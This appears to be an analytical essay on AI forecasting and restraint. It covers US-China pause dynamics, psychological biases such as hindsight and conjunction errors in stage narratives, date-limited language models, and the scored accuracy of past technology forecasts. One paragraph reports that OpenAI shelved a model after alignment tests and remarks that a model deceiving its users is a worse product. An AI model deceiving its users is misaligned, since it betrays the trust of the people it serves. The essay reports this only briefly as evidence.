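On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. This reason makes sense only in the assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma the United States would race even if China paused. Taken literally, Bessent's remark is therefore an argument for finding out what China would agree to.

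The Center for American Progress proposes talks of this kind. It wants an emergency line for urgent safety concerns, a shared definition of a threat serious enough to justify slowing down, and a working group on testing. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Talks without commitments may slightly raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other would hold back, but they do not change the payoffs.

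Expectations seem to be well below the two-thirds that the example requires. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, the control group gave a 13% chance that the United States and China would ever mutually and robustly pause AI development in the next 100 years. Participants who first read about a crisis in which advisers recommended a military strike gave 19%. However, these estimates are for both countries pausing, while the game depends on how likely one country is to hold back if the other does, which could be much higher.

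OpenAI provided a small example of restraint without a treaty. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI did this despite having strong competitors. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed a release by weeks and did not stop development. OpenAI may also have given up little by shelving the model, since one that deceives its users is a worse product. The case is good evidence against the idea that companies in a race have no choice about what they release, but very weak evidence that they would give up a large advantage.

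### Whether talk of inevitability weakens support for regulation

Surveys give little sign that voters see regulation as pointless when they think nobody can stop a technology. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that most Americans expect someone to develop superhuman AI. Yet nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. People can therefore expect an outcome and still want to influence it, though the survey cannot show whether support would be higher if they thought the outcome was open.

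Experiments have mostly varied other parts of the message. In March 2024 Anil Menon and his colleague Zhang told different groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates did not make people significantly more alarmed, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. So a date alone may do little to change attitudes.

*Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* describes experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions than those who read that it creates them. The researchers argue that telling people AI's path is not fixed could counteract this effect, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. The suggestion is reasonable,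 but the experiments compared two effects on jobs and did not vary whether people could change the outcome.

Messages about a race with China have had limited success. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, found that most of the messages it tested hardly changed Americans' preferences. The exception was a warning about the risks of an arms race, which reduced agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27%. In a later poll reported by TIME, a large majority of voters doubted that competition with China justified racing ahead without regulation. In focus groups that Engagious (2026) ran in July and August, some participants feared that American rules would not bind China, but most of those people supported a binding agreement, as players in an assurance game would.

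The closest evidence on fatalism comes from the FrameWorks Institute (2026), which advises organisations on how to explain social issues. It recommends distinguishing AI from human thinking, because this makes people less fatalistic and more open to regulation. Its *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 American adults. But the recommendation is about how to explain what AI is, and people may respond differently to a claim that nobody can stop it. A direct test would give two groups the same account of AI's benefits, risks and likely date, and tell only one group that the outcome is inevitable. It should then measure both support for regulation and willingness to act, since a fatalist might favour a law but see no point in campaigning for it.

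## Why a sequence of stages feels inevitable

Both sides of the argument about restraint appeal to history, and both already know how it turned out. Psychologists have studied for fifty years how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. They have also found that adding details to a forecast can make it more convincing when it should make it less convincing, and that people who picture an event often come to expect it.

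### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how likely one would have thought it beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called it "creeping determinism" because people come to see a result as inevitable without believing in determinism as a doctrine.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975), students in Israel read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but knew the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of them read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, based on the passage.

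| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used three other events and made 24 such comparisons in all. In every one, participants who were told an ending gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

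Readers who learn that the British won can sensibly raise their estimate, because the British were perhaps stronger than the passage suggests. Fischhoff therefore ran a second experiment in which he told people an ending but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average rise was still 9.2 points. The groups were small, though, and results varied a lot between events. In this experiment, the estimate for a British victory rose only from 29.4% to 29.8%.

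Hindsight also rarely made people completely certain, although it moved them in that direction. In the first experiment, only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

The more important result for stage narratives may be that the outcome students read affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated its importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. People who write the history of a technology as a list of stages can do something similar, choosing the inventions that led to the present and leaving out the space planes and paraglider capsules that engineers took seriously in 1960. *I knew it all along*, a doctoral dissertation on hindsight in written texts,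 found that authors' bias appears in their texts and can increase their readers' bias.

Later studies mostly support the effect but suggest that it is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, about 65% of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) had already reviewed 122 studies and called the effect small. Its correlation of 0.17 corresponds to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 estimate. Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river. The 2004 review found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to the history of technology.

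FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's second experiment and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis of all the comparisons together gave a small effect of 0.12. Both failures concerned depressive symptoms and were reported in almost the same words, so they may not be independent. Many studies have found the bias with other methods, so it is probably real, but we should not assume that it is always 10.8 points.

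### Details that make a forecast more convincing

Hindsight affects the stages that have already happened, but a different error matters for those still to come. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

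The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. But the combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes a suspension. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction error.

The causal link between the events seems to account for much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of men. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer is wrong for the same reason as before, but 58% chose it. In another version, the man over 55 was a different man, Mr G., so his age could not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack. The share of wrong answers fell to 29%.

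In a stage narrative, each step causes the next. In *AI 2027*, better coding tools speed up research, which produces better researchers, which produce superintelligence. These causal links make the whole story easier to believe, even though each added step is one more thing that could fail to happen. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out a related problem with judging probabilities from scenarios. A plan's success can be told as one good story, a series of likely steps, but no single story covers the many ways the plan could fail, each of them unlikely. Readers may therefore underestimate the overall chance of failure, even when the low probability they give each kind of failure seems reasonable.

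The Istanbul experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not whether people gave the detailed story too much probability or the bare outcome too little. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Poland was under martial law at the time, and someone who had not thought of an invasion might sensibly have raised their estimate when reminded of it. In that case, the mistake was made by the other group, who should have counted the Polish route along with every other way that relations could break down.

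A detailed account of how AI could automate its own development may bring to mind a route that readers had wrongly ignored. If so, they should raise their estimate of how likely the outcome is. But they should not think the outcome is more likely to happen by that exact route, in those months, than to happen at all.

### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment run before the 1976 American presidential election. Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

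The results of Carroll's second experiment were less clear. He asked 93 students to imagine a good or bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record, possibly because a single event is easier to picture than a season's total.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments of this kind and offered an explanation that fits long forecasts well. To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. While they do this, they look for different information, interpret the evidence differently, and pay less attention to alternatives. Some of the added confidence remains afterward. People do this exercise thoroughly when they spend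 months writing a scenario or an hour reading one.

Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones such as an inflamed liver. Those given the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to picture the illness thought they were less likely to. So imagining a forecast may make a story about factory robots more believable and a story about an unfamiliar kind of machine intelligence less believable, regardless of the evidence for either.

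Feeling certain is also a poor guide to being right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite studies in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were absolutely certain, and were even willing to bet money on their answers. In their own experiments, people judged their confidence more accurately after writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong. Writing down supporting reasons did not help. The studies used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so the 20% figure does not carry over to forecasts, but the exercise takes little effort to try.

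### The Cuban missile crisis, day by day

*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) examines how professional observers of world politics, who knew the history well, reasoned about whether past events were inevitable. One case was the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them.

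Tetlock and Lebow asked the experts when some kind of peaceful ending became inevitable. The experts then estimated the probability of a peaceful ending on each earlier day. Each expert's estimates form an inevitability curve, which rises to 100% on the date when that expert thinks peace became inevitable.

The experts also said when every more violent ending became impossible, and how likely such endings had been on the days before. These estimates form an impossibility curve, which falls to zero. Because the crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently, the two curves should add up to 100% on any given day and reach their limits on the same date.

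When the experts considered all the violent endings together, the totals came to only slightly more than 100%. Tetlock and Lebow also had experts split those endings into six types, according to whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and whether it killed fewer than a hundred people, more than a hundred with conventional weapons, or more than a hundred with nuclear weapons. The experts judged each type separately. When Tetlock and Lebow added the six probabilities, the combined estimate for violent endings was much higher, and adding the inevitability curve brought the total to well over 100%.

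To take an invented example, suppose an expert thinks that, as of 22 October, a peaceful ending was 65% likely. That leaves 35% for the six types of violent ending, or a little under 6% each on average. But an expert who looks at the types one at a time may find each quite possible and give it 10%. The violent endings then add up to 60%, which brings the total to 125%.

Someone who saw only the inevitability curve would conclude that peace had been fairly safe for days, while someone who saw only the six separate estimates would conclude that the world had been very lucky. Experts who knew the same facts supported both conclusions because the questions differed. People asked when peace became inevitable think about what favoured it, such as both leaders' fear of nuclear war. Questions about particular violent endings bring other facts to mind. On 27 October, for example, a Soviet crew shot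 down an American spy plane over Cuba, and American warships harassed a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo.

The higher estimates for the crisis aren't necessarily accurate, even though they seem to correct for hindsight. If the probabilities add up to 125%, at least some of them must be wrong, but the total doesn't show which. Splitting the alternatives can remind experts of dangers they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to give a little probability to every item on a list because each seems to deserve some. Tetlock and Lebow warned that the more effort experts put into exploring what might have happened, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many scenarios.

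Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result still depends partly on who writes the list. In the invented example, rescaling would reduce the chance of peace from 65% to 52%. But the list could also split peaceful endings into a public deal over American missiles in Turkey, a secret one, an arrangement through the United Nations, and a Soviet withdrawal with nothing in return. If the expert gave each of these 20%, peace would become more likely again.

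Experts were also more likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way if they were strongly committed to a general law of politics and preferred settled explanations. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious has a reason to think Kennedy and Khrushchev would have found a way out in any case. This correlation suggests that an expert's belief in inevitability may come from the theory rather than from details of the case. It does not show that the theorists were wrong, because if the law is correct, the near misses were less near than they looked.

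The same pair of questions works for technology. Someone who thinks superintelligence by 2035 is 80% likely should separately estimate how likely it is to be prevented by a deliberate halt, a war that cuts off the supply of chips, a long technical plateau or a loss of investment. If the combined chance of these is 50%, at least one of the estimates has to change. Similarly, a sceptic who lists ten possible obstacles and gives each a 10% chance has not shown that the outcome is impossible, even if no two obstacles can occur together. The sceptic should also estimate the probability of the outcome directly and list the ways it could come about.

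### Language models that stop at a past date

Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work.

Historians usually rely on documents from the time to learn what people expected before the outcome was known. In 1959, a NASA committee recommended building a space station before landing on the Moon, and it could not have known that Kennedy would reverse the order. But historians know which documents turned out to matter, and they can't question a committee that has dissolved.

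Language models trained only on text written before a chosen date offer a new way to estimate how likely an event seemed before it happened. An ordinary model is useless for this because its training text includes the outcome, and telling it to pretend that the year is 1913 is much like Fischhoff telling his students to ignore the ending. In late 2025, researchers working with the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth at the University of Zurich described a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, called Ranke-4B. One could ask the 1913 model how likely a general European war was and compare its answer with those of historians who know that one began the next year.

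In 2025, Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu tested how much later knowledge helps a model predict share prices. They trained a series of models on text available up to successive dates, and used them to predict the next day's prices from the news. Portfolios based on these predictions did about as well as those based on a much larger model that had been trained on later text. The researchers concluded that knowledge of the future had given the larger model only a modest advantage. That is reassuring for next-day share prices, because later text rarely mentions how a particular share moved on a particular day. But later text covers wars and inventions at length, so a model trained on it has far more information about how they turned out.

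Later knowledge can leak into a model trained on old texts through a new preface to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Even a perfectly sealed model learns only from what people published, which leaves out secret plans and most private doubts. Above all, it can show what people expected, not what had to happen. Nobody in 1913 expected penicillin, but the mould already killed bacteria. If a 1913 model gave a later event a low probability, this would show that the event was hard to foresee, but not whether anyone could have prevented it.

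### Errors in the other direction

The biases described so far make people too confident in a sequence of stages, but others make them too confident that nothing much will happen. One is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how far steady percentage growth will go. At 7% a year, a quantity reaches about 29 times its original amount in 50 years. Someone who instead adds 7% of the original amount each year will expect it to reach only four and a half times that amount.

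In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to continue it. After another five years at the same rate, the index would reach about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

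This bias is a serious problem for anyone who judges AI by what it could do a year ago. But it concerns what follows if growth continues at a given rate. Participants in these experiments could take that rate for granted, while a forecaster has to establish it. The doomsday equation of 1960 failed even though it neither underestimated growth nor got the arithmetic wrong. Someone can therefore underestimate where 1% annual growth in energy use would lead after 3,000 years and still be much too confident that that growth will last that long.

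People also mistake unfamiliar events for impossible ones. Just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people to predict what would happen on the trips. Events the participants had considered extremely unlikely or impossible took place more often than they had predicted. Afterwards, the participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred. They therefore didn't see their earlier mistake, or that it was a reason to be more careful the next time they called something impossible.

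Experts in a field can make this mistake too. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released, but he had no good reason to think that he had considered every possible method. The day after the speech, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, and a team in Chicago produced one nine years later.

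Since there are biases on both sides, an opponent can find one to explain almost any forecast. A sceptic can attribute belief in superintelligence to vivid scenarios, and a believer can attribute the sceptic's doubts to exponential growth bias. Both may be right about the psychology without learning anything about AI. A bias can explain why people accept a claim, but whether the claim is false depends on evidence about the world. Someone may believe that smoking causes cancer only because an uncle who smoked died of cancer, and the belief is still true.

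The experiments can justify modestly lowering an estimate of how likely a known outcome was. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. Suppose a historian who knows the result thinks it was 80% likely beforehand, which is odds of four to one. Halving the odds gives two to one, or 67%, so the outcome still looks likely. This correction is crude because the size of the effect varies so much between studies.

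## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

The measured accuracy of long-range forecasts depends a great deal on how researchers collect old predictions and compare them with events. The encyclopedia article *Futures Imperfect* calls Robert Heinlein science fiction's best forecaster because in 1949 he predicted the birth control pill, mobile phones, answering machines and a dozen other advances. But when researchers searched his non-fiction and counted the failures as well, they found that only about a third of his predictions had come true.

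### How to score a forecaster

A fair count of correct forecasts starts by choosing people and texts without knowing how their predictions turned out. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) reports a count of this kind. Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, asked a small firm, Arb Research, to examine predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions about technology.

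Admirers' assessments of a forecaster's accuracy can differ widely from other people's. A business partner of Ray Kurzweil's has said that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were right or nearly right. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has scored many futurists, checked the Wikipedia list that the partner cited and put the accuracy at 7%.

Another difficulty is vague wording. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts for Open Philanthropy and found that many were too vague to judge. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check against the true figure of about 370. But in 1964 experts expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can judge that without deciding what counts as reliable.

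The weather forecast comes from a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. The experts also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. They were right if wide access means thousands of people, but decades too early if it means billions. A single hit rate for the study would therefore mostly reflect how the scorer interpreted such phrases.

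Even when predictions are clearly worded, their hit rate means little unless we know how hard they were to get right. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely claims. This shows good judgement, but a forecaster who works this way will never predict a big change until it is already likely.

A simple baseline helps show how hard a set of forecasts was to get right. Suppose one forecaster correctly predicts 90% of elections in a country where the governing party wins 92% of the time. Another picks which proposed inventions will work and is right about 30% of those picks, in a field where only 5% of proposals ever work. The first has a higher hit rate but does worse than someone who always picks the governing party, while the second is right six times as often as someone picking at random.

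Philip Tetlock could compare political experts with random guessing because he gave each question a fixed set of answers. With three possible answers, a random guesser is right a third of the time. Muehlhauser found that studies of long-range technology forecasts rarely allow a convincing comparison of this kind. Most forecasters also didn't state how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether being right half the time matched their expectations.

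### What the main studies found

The table shows Arb's results for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some long-range forecasts have been impressively accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, and Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be spread all over Mars by about 1983.

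Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each one the average time span of its author's dated predictions. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for something that followed no existing trend. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Oddly, Clarke did better on these hard predictions than on the rest, though 24 is a small sample. The raters also knew what had happened, and hindsight can make a correct prediction look obvious.

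Arb's report took about eight weeks of one person's work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1 repeat part of that work on one Asimov article. The model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had. o1 is now about two years old, and a current model could probably score hundreds of forecasters with little human work, though people would still disagree about what counts as a near miss.

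In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45% had average ratings good enough to count as accurate. In computing and communications the figure was about 80%, far higher than in any other field. Business computers, satellite broadcasting to homes and cheap worldwide communication got the best ratings, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got the worst.

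Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that they meant this as a level of confidence, because they also gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations on which they would accept roughly even bets. The Brier score shows how costly such confidence is. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. At 90% confidence and 45% success, the score is

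0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45

Someone who knew nothing and gave every innovation a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. If Muehlhauser is right about what Kahn and Wiener meant, their forecasts scored worse than that, although many of the innovations they named did arrive.

Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong, mostly readers of the forum LessWrong, scored the predictions Kurzweil made in a 1999 book. The 172 predictions for 2009 received about three ratings each, and Karnofsky reports that "true" and "weakly true" were about as common as "false" and "weakly false". Many more raters scored the 105 predictions for 2019. "False" alone made up 52% of their ratings, and ratings in the two false categories outnumbered those in the two true ones by nearly three to one. Kurzweil did much worse at 20 years than at 10, but the later predictions were also bolder, so the time span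 may not be the only reason.

Larger reviews have tried to find out which methods work. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, prepared one for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that methods based on numerical trends predicted timing better than expert opinion did. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Only the method and the time span had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods and shorter spans did better.

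This does not prove that using numbers makes a forecaster more accurate. People tend to use quantitative methods where good data exist, and those subjects may be easier to predict by any method. Muehlhauser later commissioned a follow-up from Mullins on forecasts at least ten years ahead, but found its results hard to learn from and its baseline unconvincing.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favourable conclusion in 2018, judging forecasts of military technology 20 to 30 years ahead to be quite accurate overall. Karnofsky quotes overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% from the abstracts of two reviews that Muehlhauser had listed. The higher rate may reflect better forecasters or easier questions.

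### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concludes that the futurists' record looks "fine". Luu assessed the futurists on a Wikipedia list and concluded that all of them had "a poor record". Among those whose predictions were specific enough to score, Kurzweil got 7% for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

Much of the gap comes from scoring different people. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still do considerably better than his futurists under stricter rules. Different scoring rules also contribute to the gap. Karnofsky and Luu both leave ambiguous cases out of the total, but Karnofsky also leaves out near misses, which Luu counts as failures. Arb put ambiguous cases and near misses into a single category, so Luu's rule would put Asimov somewhere between the 35% and 44% in the table.

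Luu would also throw out many of Arb's successes. One is Asimov's statement that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity. Luu does not count this as a prediction, because a statement that something may happen cannot fail. He also does not count forecasts that an existing trend will get somewhat stronger.

The dispute over Kurzweil's 2019 predictions is partly about how to calculate the success rate. Karnofsky's source reported that 12% were true, but this was the share of all ratings, and raters had skipped many questions. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". Averaging is strict, because a few dissenting raters can keep a prediction from counting as true. Without the raters who skipped many questions, the median rating is "true" for 6 predictions, and the most common rating is "true" for 14. The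 same answers can therefore give a success rate of anywhere from 3% to 13%.

Karnofsky gives Kurzweil some credit for boldness. Luu replies that the predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be the dull ones, for example that the economy would not collapse. This is a strong objection, because bold predictions that mostly fail can still be valuable, but only if some of them come true.

Luu is more convincing about the quality of the evidence, and his strict rules suit anyone who wants to act on a forecast as written. They are less suitable for someone deciding which technologies to study, because a forecast can still be useful to that person if the invention arrives a year late. Karnofsky's modest claim that thoughtful people can make some non-obvious predictions decades ahead holds even under the harsher scores for Asimov. But neither writer has a baseline, so they cannot show whether these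 forecasters did better or worse than a well-informed person of the time.

Karnofsky adds that recent forecasters of AI have worked much harder, with long reports, surveys and training in estimating probabilities, and should therefore do better. Luu answers that a probability estimate is only as good as the forecaster's understanding of the subject. He found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes. His main example is the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. But Luu admits that he chose Yegge from memory, and most of those predictions looked only five to ten years ahead.

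### Feasibility, dates, adoption and social effects

A forecaster can be right that a technology is possible but wrong about when it will arrive, whether people will want it, or what it will do to society. Arb's raters separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture, which allows a rough comparison. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

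| Author | What technology could do | Effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

All three did better on capabilities. Muehlhauser had formed a similar impression from reading many old predictions. In *Futurism's Track Record*, he writes that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become feasible, but too optimistic about dates and poor at predicting commercial success and social consequences.

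Forecasters often predict technologies too early. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate between languages by the early 2000s. Luu still found such translation poor in 2022, but by 2025 Samsung, Google and Apple had all built it into their phones. Kurzweil was right that the technology was feasible but at least fifteen years too early. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote in 1981 that many space colonies would exist by about 2010, but their feasibility remains unproven.

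Adoption depends on what people want and what else they can buy. Looking back at Kahn and Wiener, Kay (1998) noted in *The future is not what it used to be* that automated department stores had become feasible but shoppers didn't want them. Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that telephone lines would get cheaper. He concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

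Predictions of social effects have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1964 Asimov predicted a worldwide campaign for birth control by 2014. Scientific American attributes several of his failed predictions to a lack of political will, since the technology existed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When that didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

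Forecasters have also underestimated technological change. Kay thought that someone extrapolating in 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport and medicine, and too little in electronics. Muehlhauser's impression is that educated opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will become feasible. People with detailed knowledge of an industry can also make this mistake. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain a significant share of the market.

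### When extrapolating a trend works

Trend forecasts are the main exception to the poor record on dates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested them with hindcasts, which use only data up to a past date to predict what followed. They collected cost records for 66 products, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Using six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

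Their model is a version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage on average, with a random surprise each year:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the average yearly change and n the surprise. The surprises do not cancel out, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. If K is the size of a typical surprise and the forecaster has estimated μ from m yearly changes, the typical error after τ years is

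K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from surprises that build up over time. The second comes from getting the average slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
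| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 23.5 | 11.2 |

The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted for this and then forecast the price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. The central forecast for 2030 works out at about $0.15, with a 95% range from roughly $0.02 to $1.13 and a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese factories were already selling panels for about $0.10 a watt, which was below the central forecast for 2030 but within the range.

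That range is very wide even though Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data, partly because solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s. An honest forecast of a trend 17 years ahead therefore gives a wide range, unlike most stage narratives, which give single dates.

The method also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 products whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. Experts had expected nuclear electricity to get cheaper, and for decades their estimates of its costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. The test therefore shows that improving technologies tend to keep improving, but it does not identify in advance which ones will. There was also some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead.

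Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on this law were only slightly better than those based on time alone. When one method was too optimistic, the other usually was too, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

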